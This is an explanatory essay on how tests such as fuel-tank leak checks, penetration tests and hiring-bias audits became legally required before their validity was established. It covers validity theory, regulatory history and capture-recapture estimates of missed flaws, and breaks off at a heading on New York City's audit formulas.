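# How testing practices become legal requirements before anyone has shown what they measure

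## What makes a test valid, and how a test becomes law

Laws, regulations and commercial contracts often require organisations to run tests, such as checking fuel tanks for leaks, computer networks for weak points, hiring software for bias, or AI systems for harmful behaviour. Many of these tests began as customs within a trade. Codification makes the custom compulsory through a statute, a regulation, a contract or a technical standard that the law relies on.

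Testing requirements differ in whether they specify what the test must be able to find. Visa's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2004) required businesses that handle card data to carry out a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find weaknesses, "at least once a year" and after any major change. It did not specify what the test had to be able to find. By contrast, *Methods of release detection for tanks*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires a tightness test for underground fuel tanks to be able to detect a leak of 0.1 gallon per hour, after allowing for complications such as fuel that shrinks as it cools. A neighbouring section, which FindLaw reproduces, sets the probability of detecting a leak of that size at 0.95 and the probability of a false alarm at 0.05.

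The comparison makes the tank rule look a little better than it should, because a leak can be measured in gallons per hour, while there is no agreed unit for the security of a network or the fairness of a hiring tool. Much of the difficulty with compulsory testing starts with the lack of such a unit.

### Validity, reliability and predictive value

Psychologists developed most of the vocabulary for test validity because they had long been trying to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl stated their central point in the founding paper, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955): "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion that someone draws from a result. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick widened the idea to cover the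 actions people take on a result. He also applied it to any way of summarising consistent behaviour, including that of institutions and objects, so the vocabulary can be used for tanks and software.

The British driving test is a useful example because researchers have studied it closely. An examiner watches a learner drive for about forty minutes. The learner fails for one serious or dangerous fault, or for sixteen minor ones. One person may conclude from a pass that the learner drove acceptably that morning, another that the learner is a safe driver, and an insurer that the learner will have few crashes. Evidence for one of these conclusions may not support the others.

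A test is reliable if repeating it, or having another competent tester do it, gives the same result. Baughan and Sexton, in *Driving Tests* (2001), persuaded 366 learners who had already booked a test to take another within a few days. Neither the learners nor the second examiner knew the first result. Only 64% got the same result twice, and of the 137 who passed the first time, 57 failed the second. Two unrelated tests with the same pass rates would have given the same result about 52% of the time by chance.

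The examiners probably did not cause the inconsistency, since two examiners in the same car nearly always agree. Baughan and Sexton attribute most of it to learners who take the test when they are only just good enough. In their simplified model, a learner commits on average *m* serious faults per drive, and the faults occur at random. The chance of a clean drive is e^(−m), and two tests give the same result with probability (e^(−m))² + (1 − e^(−m))². The tests agree 83% of the time for a very good driver (*m* = 0.1) and 96% of the time for a very poor one (*m* = 4). At *m* = 1 agreement drops to 53%, close to a coin toss, even though the examiner makes no mistakes and the learner's ability never changes. Reliability therefore depends partly on who takes the test, and a figure from one population may not hold in another.

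Predictive value is how well a result forecasts a later outcome that people care about. To measure it, researchers give the test, wait, record the outcome and check whether the two are related. Baughan and Sexton matched the test records of 29,559 new drivers with the accidents those drivers reported in their first six months. The number of minor faults on the test was unrelated to the number of accidents among men, and only weakly related among women. After adjusting for age, mileage and night driving, the researchers did find a relation. People with many faults seemed to be less safe per mile, but they drove less, and less often in the dark. The study could follow only people who had passed, so it cannot show how many accidents those who failed would have had.

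In *Equality in the driving test*, Smith, Christmas and colleagues (2025) report that men pass the practical test more often than women, by around five percentage points, yet have a higher risk of injury collisions once they start driving. This comparison is between groups, so the test may still separate safer from less safe drivers among men. But ninety years after Britain made the test compulsory, Smith and colleagues list the link between test performance and later safety as a question that still needs research.

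A test has construct validity if it measures the property that people take it to measure, in this case safe driving. Cronbach and Meehl argued that construct validity has to be considered when no single outcome defines the property. Crashes do not define safe driving, because they are rare and depend on mileage, luck and other motorists. Messick described two ways in which a test can fail to measure the intended property. It can be too narrow, as when forty minutes beside an examiner reveal little about how someone drives alone. It can also measure something irrelevant. Nerves may lower some learners' results, since women are more likely than men to attribute a failure to nervousness, while a learner who has rehearsed the examiner's set routes may get a better result than their driving deserves.

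A test can do good even when its results mean little. British learner drivers do not have to take a fixed number of lessons, so the prospect of failing is a large part of why they practise. Baughan and Sexton point out that a test with no reliability among the people who actually take it could still improve road safety, provided it would dependably fail anyone who attempted it far too early. Messick counts such consequences as part of validity, but for compulsory tests it is safer to separate a test's effects from what its results show. A duty to test may make firms more careful, but that is no evidence that a firm which passed is secure or fair.

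### Why a clean result can do harm

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that until there is evidence that a test is valid, a user has no justification for basing final decisions on it and can at best treat the results as suggestions to confirm by other means. A clean result encourages such final decisions because it gives people a reason to stop looking.

Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tanks leak.

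| Test | Leaking tanks that pass | Sound tanks that pass | Chance that a tank with a clean result leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95% of leaks, 5% false alarms | 5 | 855 | 0.6% |
| Catches 50% of leaks, 5% false alarms | 50 | 855 | 5.5% |
| Raises the alarm at random for 5% of tanks | 95 | 855 | 10% |

After a random test, the owner has a certificate, but the chance of a leak is still one in ten. The certificate looks the same in every row, so the owner can't tell which row applies unless someone has measured the test's detection rate.

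American tank owners were in roughly this position in the 1980s. Companies that sold tightness tests often claimed to detect leaks of 0.05 gallon per hour. In 1986 and 1987, Vista Research's *Evaluation of volumetric leak-detection methods for underground fuel-storage tanks* measured the smallest leak that each of 25 commercial methods could detect with a 95% probability of detection and a 5% probability of false alarm. The results ranged from 0.07 to 1.84 gallons per hour. If the worst method's errors scattered evenly around the true leak rate, a tank losing 0.92 gallons per hour, or 22 gallons a day, had a 50% chance of passing.

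The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) paid for this research to write its rule. Vista Research's *Volumetric leak detection methods for underground fuel storage tanks* lists the programme's first aim as producing the technical data needed for leak-detection regulations. Vista Research's *Evaluation of the accuracy of volumetric leak-detection methods for underground storage tanks* attributes the poor results to how testers carried out the tests, and concludes that fairly modest changes would fix the problem without a redesign of the equipment. The agency then set a standard that few methods on the market could meet. The rule required 0.1 gallons per hour, and the programme's own reports disagree on whether one method or five did better than about 0.15. Tightness testers had until December 1990 to demonstrate the required error rates.

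The agency still requires evidence of this kind. In its general guidance on evaluating leak-detection methods, EPA (2019) has evaluators try a method on a tank with no leak and then with leaks of known size that they create. Cronbach and Meehl had described the same check for psychological tests, in which researchers change the property and see whether the score changes.

A test that works in one setting needs new evidence to show that it works in another. Regulators wrote the rule with tanks of about 8,000 to 10,000 gallons in mind, but it also covers tanks of up to 50,000 gallons. *Evaluation of volumetric leak detection systems for large underground tanks* notes that the accuracy of the tests on tanks that large was not well known and that very few data existed.

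AI evaluation is at an earlier stage. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a field with virtually no established standards of best practice, in which benchmarks and audits fail to give assurance about how a system performs across domains and user groups. Even when a system predicts accurately, its scores can be misinterpreted. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of a hiring system that correctly predicts how long people stay in a job. That accuracy does not justify an employer in reading a low score as a sign of laziness, because people also leave jobs over bad working conditions or for better offers.

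### The routes into law

A test can become compulsory in several ways, and the route largely settles who decides what the test consists of.

| Route | How it works | Who decides the content of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Named in a statute | The legislature writes the duty to test into the act itself | The legislature, or testers and their clients if the act gives only a name |
| Defined by a regulator | An agency uses powers under a statute to write the test, or the performance it must reach | The agency |
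| Incorporation by reference, fixed edition | The law requires compliance with one dated edition of a document written elsewhere | The outside body, until the lawmaker adopts a newer edition |
| Incorporation by reference, current edition | The law requires compliance with whatever edition is current | The outside body, now and in future |
| Presumption of conformity | A product that meets a named standard counts as meeting the law unless someone shows otherwise | The standards body, subject to the authority that recognises the standard |
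| Safe harbour | A firm that follows a stated practice gains protection from liability | Whoever wrote the practice |
| Private contract | A company makes testing a condition of doing business with it | The party with more bargaining power |
| Voluntary pledge that hardens | Firms promise to test, and a later law or contract turns the promise into a duty | At first, the firms that made the promise |

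A statute that only names a test delegates the most authority, and does so least visibly. In practice, testing firms and their clients decide what the law means, though no one appointed them to write it. Incorporation by reference at least shows who wrote the standard, but lawmakers still have to choose which edition to adopt. They can read a fixed edition before adopting it, but it goes out of date. Adopting whichever edition is current keeps the law up to date with the field, but lets a private body change the law without another vote.

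A presumption of conformity and a safe harbour both leave firms formally free to use a different practice. Few will want to if they would then have to prove compliance from scratch, so an optional practice can become the normal one without anyone requiring it. The European Union uses the presumption in much of its product law, through harmonised standards, which are technical standards written at the European Commission's request.

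Contracts can spread a test as widely as a regulation does. Visa required businesses to write its security requirements into their agreements with any outside company with access to card data, so the duty passed down the supply chain without legislation.

Rules often mix the routes. For fuel tanks, EPA sets what a test must detect but leaves the method to vendors. It does not test or approve products. It accepts proof of performance under its own procedures, a national body's consensus standard, or a procedure that a recognised association or independent laboratory judges equivalent. Vendors may even run EPA's procedure on their own products, although regulators and tank owners generally prefer an independent evaluator.

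Guidance that addresses validity is not always legally binding. Mukundan and colleagues compare the EU's AI Act with a playbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The playbook discusses construct validity by name and warns about stand-in measures for qualities such as honesty or "hireability", but firms do not have to follow it. The Act is binding within its scope, and for high-risk systems it addresses developers' assumptions about what their data measure and sets duties on testing and accuracy.

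None of this shows that lawmakers should always wait for proof. Waiting also harms people, and a duty to test can produce the evidence that was missing when the duty began. To find out from the record whether a particular rule came before the evidence, one can ask exactly what the rule required, what anyone knew about the test at the time, and what people learned about it afterwards.

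## Penetration testing: from a card-industry contract to statute

In the early 1970s the US military had specialists, known as tiger teams, try to break into its own computers, and they nearly always succeeded. Experts who studied their work still warned against treating a failed attack as evidence that a system was secure. Willis Ware's task force for the Defense Department had reported in *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970) that nobody could realistically verify that a large software system was free of errors. James Anderson advised the Air Force in his *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) to build systems around a core small enough to analyse completely. Two Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, made a similar case in *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974) after breaking into Multics, one of the most carefully protected operating systems of the time.

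If a penetration tester breaks in, the route they took proves that a flaw exists. If they fail, the system may be sound, or the team may have run out of time or ideas. Penetration tests therefore have a very low rate of false alarms but an unknown probability of detection, in the terms used for testing fuel tanks.

### Twenty years of revisions

Visa added a yearly penetration test to merchants' contracts in December 2004. Requirement 11.3 of its standard, which set out the test in a single sentence, did not define a penetration test, set a qualification for the tester or require the merchant to fix what the tester found.

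The same document was exact about other requirements. It set a minimum password length of seven characters and required quarterly vulnerability scans, which are largely automated searches for known weaknesses. Only a vendor that the card industry had approved could run the scans from outside the network. But for the penetration test, requirement 11.3 gave an inspector no basis for distinguishing between a merchant that hired an expert for a month and one that paid someone to run a scanner for an afternoon.

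Visa and four other card brands founded the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006 to maintain the standard. In a short 2008 supplement on requirement 11.3, the Council explained that a scan identifies weaknesses, while a penetration test is an attempt to exploit them. The supplement was only advice, so a merchant could ignore it and still comply with the standard.

Version 3.0 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard* (2013) made it compulsory for each firm to adopt a testing methodology based on an accepted approach, such as a testing guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Testers had to attack the whole boundary around the systems that handle card data, from inside and outside the network, and check that any barriers between those systems and the rest of the network worked. They also had to look for a minimum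 list of common software flaws and consider threats from the previous 12 months. The firm had to correct exploitable weaknesses and repeat the test to confirm the fixes. The Council gave firms until 30 June 2015, ten and a half years after Visa's sentence, to adopt the methodology.

Version 3.0 also listed what an assessor should examine to check a firm's compliance: the test's methodology, scope and results, and whether the tester was qualified and independent. This evidence can show that a test took place and covered the right systems, but not how many weaknesses the tester missed. The penetration test has no pass mark, unlike the scan from outside the network, in which no weakness may score 4.0 or more on a common ten-point severity scale.

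In March 2015 the PCI Security Standards Council replaced its 2008 supplement with *Penetration Testing Guidance*, about forty pages of advice. It says the difference between a penetration test and a scan "still causes confusion within the industry". A scan takes seconds or minutes per machine, while a test takes days or weeks of mostly manual work. According to the guidance, tests where the firm gives the tester no information beforehand have very little value for card-industry purposes, because they may take more time and money and produce less accurate results.

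Eight years later, Happe and Cito interviewed twelve security professionals, mostly in Central Europe, for *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023). The interviewees still disagreed about where a vulnerability assessment ends and a penetration test begins. Broadly, an assessment covers many machines in two to four days, and a penetration test examines one target in depth over five to ten. Two firms can use different procedures and both report a penetration test, which makes the results less reliable even when their testers are equally skilled.

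By June 2024, the standard that Visa started included the warning from the 1970s. The guidance notes in version 4.0.1 say that a penetration test "is not truly a 'test'" because nobody can classify its outcome as a pass or a fail. According to the notes, the best outcome is a list of weaknesses that the firm did not know about, and a test that finds nothing typically reflects shortcomings in the tester rather than good security at the firm. But a firm whose test finds nothing still meets the requirement if the tester was qualified and independent and followed the firm's methodology.

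### From contract to law

Nevada's legislature adopted the card standard in 2009. Under section 603A.215 of the Nevada Revised Statutes, a business that accepts payment cards in the state must comply with the current version of the standard by the date that the standard or the Council sets. When the Council made a testing methodology compulsory in 2015, its deadline became a legal deadline in Nevada without another vote by the legislature.

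Under the statute's safe harbour, a business that complies is not liable for damages after a data breach unless its own gross negligence or intentional misconduct caused the breach. This bargain is defensible because it rewards merchants for taking a long list of precautions, most of which have nothing to do with penetration tests. But it also gives legal weight to the mere fact that a test took place. A merchant whose tester found nothing has as good a defence as one who repaired twenty flaws that a tester found, even though an empty report is a bad sign under the Council's own guidance.

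Financial regulators preferred to write their own definitions. New York's Department of Financial Services included one in its 2017 cybersecurity rules for banks, insurers and other financial firms. The definition, reproduced in Proteus-Cyber's *Penetration Testing*, requires a tester to try to "circumvent or defeat the security features" of the firm's systems. The Council had described the purpose of a test in almost the same words in 2015. New York's definition sets no minimum level of effort or skill, so a short, clumsy attempt would satisfy it.

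US derivatives regulation is slightly stricter on this point. The rule in LegalFix's *Section 39.18* covers clearing organisations, which stand between buyers and sellers of derivatives. It defines external penetration testing as attempts to get into their systems from outside "to identify and exploit vulnerabilities". A scan alone would not qualify, because it does not exploit the vulnerabilities it finds.

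The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) modelled its own rule largely on New York's. The FTC's Safeguards Rule covers financial businesses, including mortgage brokers and car dealers that arrange credit. Since 2003 it had required them to "regularly test or otherwise monitor" their main protections, without specifying how. *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021) rewrote the rule and copied New York's definition of a penetration test almost word for word.

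Like New York's rule, it also lets firms choose between monitoring their systems continuously and testing them periodically. According to the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), a firm without effective continuous monitoring must commission a penetration test every year and a vulnerability assessment at least every six months. Institutions that hold information on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from both the monitoring and the testing.

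The FTC's rule treats continuous monitoring and penetration testing as substitutes, although they produce different information. Monitoring can reveal a change or an intrusion as it happens, while a penetration test checks whether someone could get in. The FTC still allows firms to choose between them, an option it borrowed from New York, whose own rules no longer include it. As amended in November 2023, New York's rules require a yearly penetration test from inside and outside the network, whether or not the firm monitors continuously.

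The FTC's evidence came from 28 comments on the old rule in 2016, 49 comments on its proposal in 2019, a workshop with about 20 security experts in 2020, and another 11 comments afterwards. Industry groups generally opposed the changes, while consumer groups, academics and security experts generally supported them. Security experts know a lot about what penetration tests find, but they are less able to judge whether firms that test suffer fewer breaches, because they seldom see comparable firms that don't test. The FTC did not commission a study comparing the two groups of firms.

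Two of the five commissioners, Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson, voted against both the proposal and the final rule. In 2019 they objected that New York's rules were too recent for anyone to have data on their effects. In 2021 they argued that the record did not show a need for such detailed duties, which might lead firms to tick boxes instead of addressing their own particular risks. Their point about evidence was a good one, and it was easier to address by 2021, because the FTC could have examined the results of four years under New York's rules. But the old rule had no evidence behind it either, and delay would have kept it in place. It let firms decide what counted as regular testing, while the new definition, though weak, gave the FTC something to enforce.

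The European Union set much more detailed rules for how the test is conducted. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires nearly all financial firms to run a testing programme. Firms that the authorities select, mostly large or systemically important ones, must also undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. The testers gather intelligence on the attackers who plausibly threaten that firm, imitate their methods and attack the live systems behind its critical functions. Only a few people at the firm know about the test in advance. A supplementary 2025 regulation requires the active attack to last at least twelve weeks.

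This probably improves construct validity, because a bank's staff have to notice and respond to the attack, which a week-long test of a single application leaves out. It does much less to establish how many weaknesses the testers would find. Happe and Cito describe the red teams that carry out such attacks as pursuing one objective rather than broad coverage. A team that reaches a bank's payment system has found one way in and may have missed several others.

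After the test, the authority issues an attestation that the firm carried it out according to the requirements, so that authorities in other member states can accept it. The attestation covers the procedure and does not certify that the firm is secure.

American hospitals may eventually face a similar duty. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) regulates the security of health data under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). In January 2025 it proposed tighter rules in *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information*. The proposal would require a penetration test at least every 12 months and a vulnerability scan at least every six, according to Higgins and Hafkey's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*. HHS received nearly 5,000 comments. More than 100 health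 systems and other providers asked it to withdraw the proposal because of the cost and the deadlines, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*.

HHS has not withdrawn the proposed rule, but in 2026 it moved the expected date of a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the work from "final rule stage" to "long term actions". In *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine suspects that HHS will adopt only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones. Until a final rule takes effect, the existing rule stays in force, as HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM* confirms, and that rule does not mention penetration tests.

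The proposal also shows how hard it is to keep a technical rule current. It would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" and passwords that follow the recommendations of a current authoritative source, but it names no source. The EHR Association, a trade body for makers of health-record software, objects in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) that firms would have to guess what compliance means. It wants HHS to name a set of healthcare security practices maintained by a partnership of government and industry. That partnership last updated its main publications in 2023 and has issued nothing new since 2024. Naming its practices would tell firms what to follow, but it would also tie a legal duty to a source that is already falling behind.

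### What one tester finds

How much a clean report means depends on the share of flaws that a tester usually finds. Happe and Cito's twelve interviews can help show why testers miss flaws, but they can't measure how often. The interviewees dreaded overlooking a weakness that an attacker later used. At least one found web tests monotonous and began to lose motivation after three or four days of a job that typically takes five to ten. Most tests involve only one or two people. Testers use checklists, automated scans and second opinions from colleagues to protect quality, but they usually have only partial information about the system and cannot cover all of it.

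A second tester who examines the same system independently makes a rough estimate possible. Suppose that the first tester finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, and that 4 flaws appear on both lists. The second tester has found 4 of the first tester's 12, or one third. If the second tester also finds one third of all the flaws in the system, then the 10 flaws on the second list are a third of the total:

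12 × 10 / 4 = 30

Together the testers have found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different flaws out of an estimated 30, so an estimated 12 are undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and count how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

On these figures, the first tester found 40% of the flaws and the second found 33%. The fuel-tank rule requires a 95% probability of detecting a leak. Either tester's report could have looked thorough on its own, and a reader could tell how much each had missed only by comparing the two.

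The estimate depends heavily on the overlap between the lists.

| Flaws on both lists | Different flaws found | Estimated total | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 19 | 40 | 21 |
| 4 | 18 | 30 | 12 |
| 5 | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| 6 | 16 | 20 | 4 |

A single decision about whether two entries describe the same flaw can change the estimated total from 30 to 24 or 40. A standard correction for small samples gives an estimate of about 28, with a 95% range from 18, the number of flaws already found, to about 41.

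A worse problem than the small numbers is that the calculation assumes a flaw on the first tester's list is no easier for the second tester to find than any other flaw. Real testers probably violate this assumption. One interviewee told Happe and Cito, "We look for obvious vulnerabilities, those that jump out immediately". Others look for flaws they have exploited before. Many companies build their checklists from the same public standards, and every web tester in the study used the same program to intercept traffic. Two testers will therefore tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

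Suppose the system has 40 flaws, 10 easy to find and 30 hard. The first tester finds 6 of the easy ones and 6 of the hard ones, and the second finds 5 of each. If chance decides which flaws each tester finds within a group, the average overlap is 6 × 5 / 10 = 3 easy flaws and 6 × 5 / 30 = 1 hard flaw. The lists again contain 12 and 10 flaws with 4 in common, so the estimate is again 30. That estimate implies that 12 flaws remain undiscovered, when the actual number is 22.

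The size of the error depends on how closely the testers' strengths match. Let *N* be the true number of flaws, and let *p* and *q* be the two testers' chances of finding a particular flaw. With averages *p̄* and *q̄* across all the flaws, the estimate comes out at roughly

*N* × *p̄q̄* / (*p̄q̄* + cov(*p*, *q*))

where the covariance, cov(*p*, *q*), is positive if the flaws that are easy for one tester are also easy for the other. In the example *p̄* is 0.30, *q̄* is 0.25 and the covariance is 0.025, which gives 40 × 0.075 / 0.100 = 30.

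Nothing in the two lists limits how large this error can be. If a system had 5 easy flaws, of which each tester found 4, and 60 hard ones, of which one tester found 8 and the other 6, it would on average produce the same lists and leave 47 flaws undiscovered. A flaw that neither tester could find does not affect the calculation.

The estimate can also be too high if one tester concentrates on web applications and the other on the internal network, because their lists will overlap less than their abilities would suggest. But when two testers do the same job with similar tools and checklists, 12 missed flaws is more likely to be too low than too high. Most firms don't have even this optimistic estimate for their own tests, because none of these rules requires two independent testers to examine the same system.

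### Whether testing prevents breaches

A count of flaws is a weak measure of security, because attackers use only a small fraction of existing weaknesses. It would be better to measure whether firms that commission penetration tests suffer fewer incidents. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, looked for this kind of evidence on security measures in general. They collected 18 studies of real organisations facing real attackers, 11 from industry and 7 from universities, and extracted 128 variables, each with a figure for how strongly it was related to an outcome such as an insurance claim or an infected machine. Because the studies measured different things in different ways, they looked for security measures that consistently ranked highly across studies.

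The strongest predictor was the organisation's attack surface, the parts of its systems that an attacker can reach. This link partly reflects size. In a study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network, and adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. But firms can also reduce their attack surface by closing unused connections and removing unneeded features. The insurance broker Marsh found that firms without such hardening were 5.58 times as likely to make a cyber insurance claim as firms with it. The next highest ratio for any measure in the study was 2.92.

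Speed in applying security patches came second. The insurer Coalition found that policyholders with software no longer supported by its maker were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim.

Woods and Seymour do not discuss penetration testing's effect or give an estimate of it. Some of the 128 variables may touch on it, but the review describes them in groups, not one by one. This gap is not evidence that testing fails, and Woods and Seymour themselves advise against reading much into the absence of findings about a particular measure. Researchers study what they can easily measure, and many of the studies they reviewed relied on scans from outside the network, which can detect an open connection but not whether the firm hired a tester.

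They are more sceptical about compulsory measures in general, and conclude that mandates for specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk. Their best example is multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from an app. It reduced the risk to individual accounts by 99% in a Microsoft study, but had the weakest effect of the eleven controls in Marsh's study of whole organisations. This may be because Marsh's larger clients face more capable attackers, but another likely explanation is that organisations introduce the measure unevenly and leave gaps. How well a firm implements a control seems to matter more than whether it can report having one.

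Patching illustrates the same difficulty. A law that required firms to patch everything within a fixed number of days would waste much of their effort, because only about 5% of known vulnerabilities are ever exploited. The US government instead paid for public catalogues of vulnerabilities that help firms decide what to patch first, including a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. Woods and Seymour suggest that this support may partly explain why patching works so well.

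The evidence for their conclusion about mandates is indirect. Nearly all the studies report correlations, many come from companies with products to sell, and none of the results they describe compares firms under a mandate with similar firms that are not. Marsh's figures are not adjusted for other differences between firms.

Their findings also suggest a case for penetration tests. If controls fail because firms implement them unevenly, a good tester helps by finding the one server that the new login system never reached. The tester's report may also list exposed services to close and missing patches to install, and doing so would improve the firm's standing on the two strongest predictors in the review. But firms can treat a legal duty to test as a formality and carry it out as unevenly as any other control, and the definitions in New York's and the FTC's rules do little to prevent that.

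Insurers could supply some of the missing evidence fairly cheaply. Marsh already links clients' answers on security questionnaires to their later claims, and could also ask how many days the last penetration test took and whether the firm fixed the problems it found. The answers would need careful interpretation, because firms that test well probably do other things well too. Woods and Seymour report a similar problem in another study, in which 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, against 81% of those without it. An extra login step does not help a firm restore its files, so the difference probably reflects better security overall.

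Compulsory testing makes it harder to compare tested firms with similar untested ones, because fewer remain untested. The Safeguards Rule exempts institutions with fewer than 5,000 consumers from the testing requirement, so researchers could still compare breaches at institutions just above and just below that threshold. But institutions above it must also write a risk assessment, prepare an incident plan and report to the board, so any difference would reflect all of these requirements together, not penetration testing alone.

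## Hiring-bias audits: a threshold from the 1970s applied to algorithms

Unlike the rules on penetration testing, American employment law has had a numerical threshold for judging results since 1972. If one group of applicants passes a hiring test at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group, the employer may have to show that the test is related to the job. In 2021 New York City based a compulsory audit of hiring software on the same calculation, but did not require employers to show that the software's results are related to the job.

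### Where 0.80 came from

In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered a power company that required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both excluded Black applicants disproportionately. The Court held that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 can prohibit such a requirement even if the employer did not intend to discriminate, a doctrine lawyers call disparate impact. An employer can defend a requirement by showing that it is related to job performance, but the Court did not say how large a gap in pass rates had to be before the employer had to justify the requirement.

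California's Fair Employment Practice Commission assembled an advisory committee on employment testing the same year, and the guidelines that followed in October 1972 included an 80% test. Daniel Biddle's handbook *Adverse Impact and Test Validation* gives a participant's account of how the committee arrived at the figure. Members wanted a test of statistical significance but thought the commission's field staff could not realistically carry one out. They also had to settle a disagreement between those who favoured 70% and those who favoured 90%.

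The 0.80 threshold was a compromise, and no study had found that discrimination starts there. This matters less if an agency only uses the number to decide which employers to look at first. An agency with a small staff needs some cutoff, and a simple ratio is easy to calculate and hard to dispute.

In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Departments of Labor and Justice, and the Civil Service Commission, which oversaw federal hiring, jointly adopted the threshold in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. According to the opening section of the EEOC regulation, the agencies wanted to hold the government to the same principles as other employers. Under the Guidelines, agencies generally regard a selection rate for any group that is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", their term for disparate impact.

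In 1979 the agencies published questions and answers that called the figure a rule of thumb, "not intended as a legal definition", and gave examples of when to depart from it. In one, an employer hires 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.67, but the agencies would not act on so few people without more evidence. In another, a rule against hiring anyone with an arrest record excludes 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of others. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so the ratio is 0.94. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the national figures behind the example were reliable and Hispanic applicants were two and a half times as likely to be excluded.

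The ratio was only the first step. The Guidelines treat a procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory "unless the procedure has been validated". An employer can validate a test by showing that its scores predict or correlate with important parts of the work, that its content is representative of the job, or that it measures a characteristic that matters for doing the job well (construct validity). Employers do not have to validate tests that have no adverse impact, so the Guidelines never required evidence that every hiring test works.

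### The Guidelines lose their government backing

The Guidelines are still in the Code of Federal Regulations, but most of the agencies that wrote them no longer support them. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end the use of disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The EEOC then stopped investigating disparate-impact complaints, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, denounced the enforcement plan that set out the new priorities and pointed to the growing use of AI hiring tools that can be biased.

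In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further, concluding in a formal opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), that the Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional. The opinion argues that nearly every hiring requirement affects some group more than another, so employers who fear liability will start making decisions by race. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that this was itself discrimination.

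The Office of Legal Counsel also objects to how much work validation requires. It counts 34 "essential" items that an employer must document to show that a test predicts performance, 19 to show that its content represents the job, and 25 to show construct validity, meaning that it measures a trait important to the job. Under the Office's reading of the law, selection procedures such as aptitude tests and background checks are presumed to be job-related, and an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

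The complaint about paperwork is reasonable, and the New Haven case shows that employers face real pressure. But a presumption that tests are job-related would remove much of the legal incentive to find out whether they are, and it would have applied to the intelligence test in *Griggs*.

The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), a professional body for people who study and design hiring tests, had defended the Guidelines in *The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2025). It described them as a clear, research-supported framework and warned that repealing them without a replacement would undermine hiring on merit. That defence is more convincing for the duty to validate tests than for the 0.80 threshold.

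The agencies have since moved at different speeds:

- On 24 June 2026, fifteen days after the opinion, the White House's regulatory office renewed its approval of the Guidelines' recordkeeping requirements until June 2029, as DirectEmployers (2026) reports.
- In early July the EEOC announced plans to rescind both the Guidelines and those recordkeeping requirements, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements, Selection Procedures* (2026).
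- The Office of Personnel Management, which succeeded the Civil Service Commission, deleted references to the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations. OPM kept the requirement that federal hiring tests be job-related and based on a sound analysis of the job. The change took effect on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.
- The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* took effect on 26 October. The regulations it covers include the department's own copy of the Guidelines, which applied to federal contractors.

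Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent its proposed rescission to the White House for review. The agency does not appear to have completed the rescission by early December 2026, and the existing duties remain in force until it does. Rescission would not abolish disparate-impact liability, because Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991 and only Congress can remove it. Christopher Patrick, an employment lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, notes that workers can still sue and that courts continue to cite the Guidelines as the standard approach.

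### New York City's formulas

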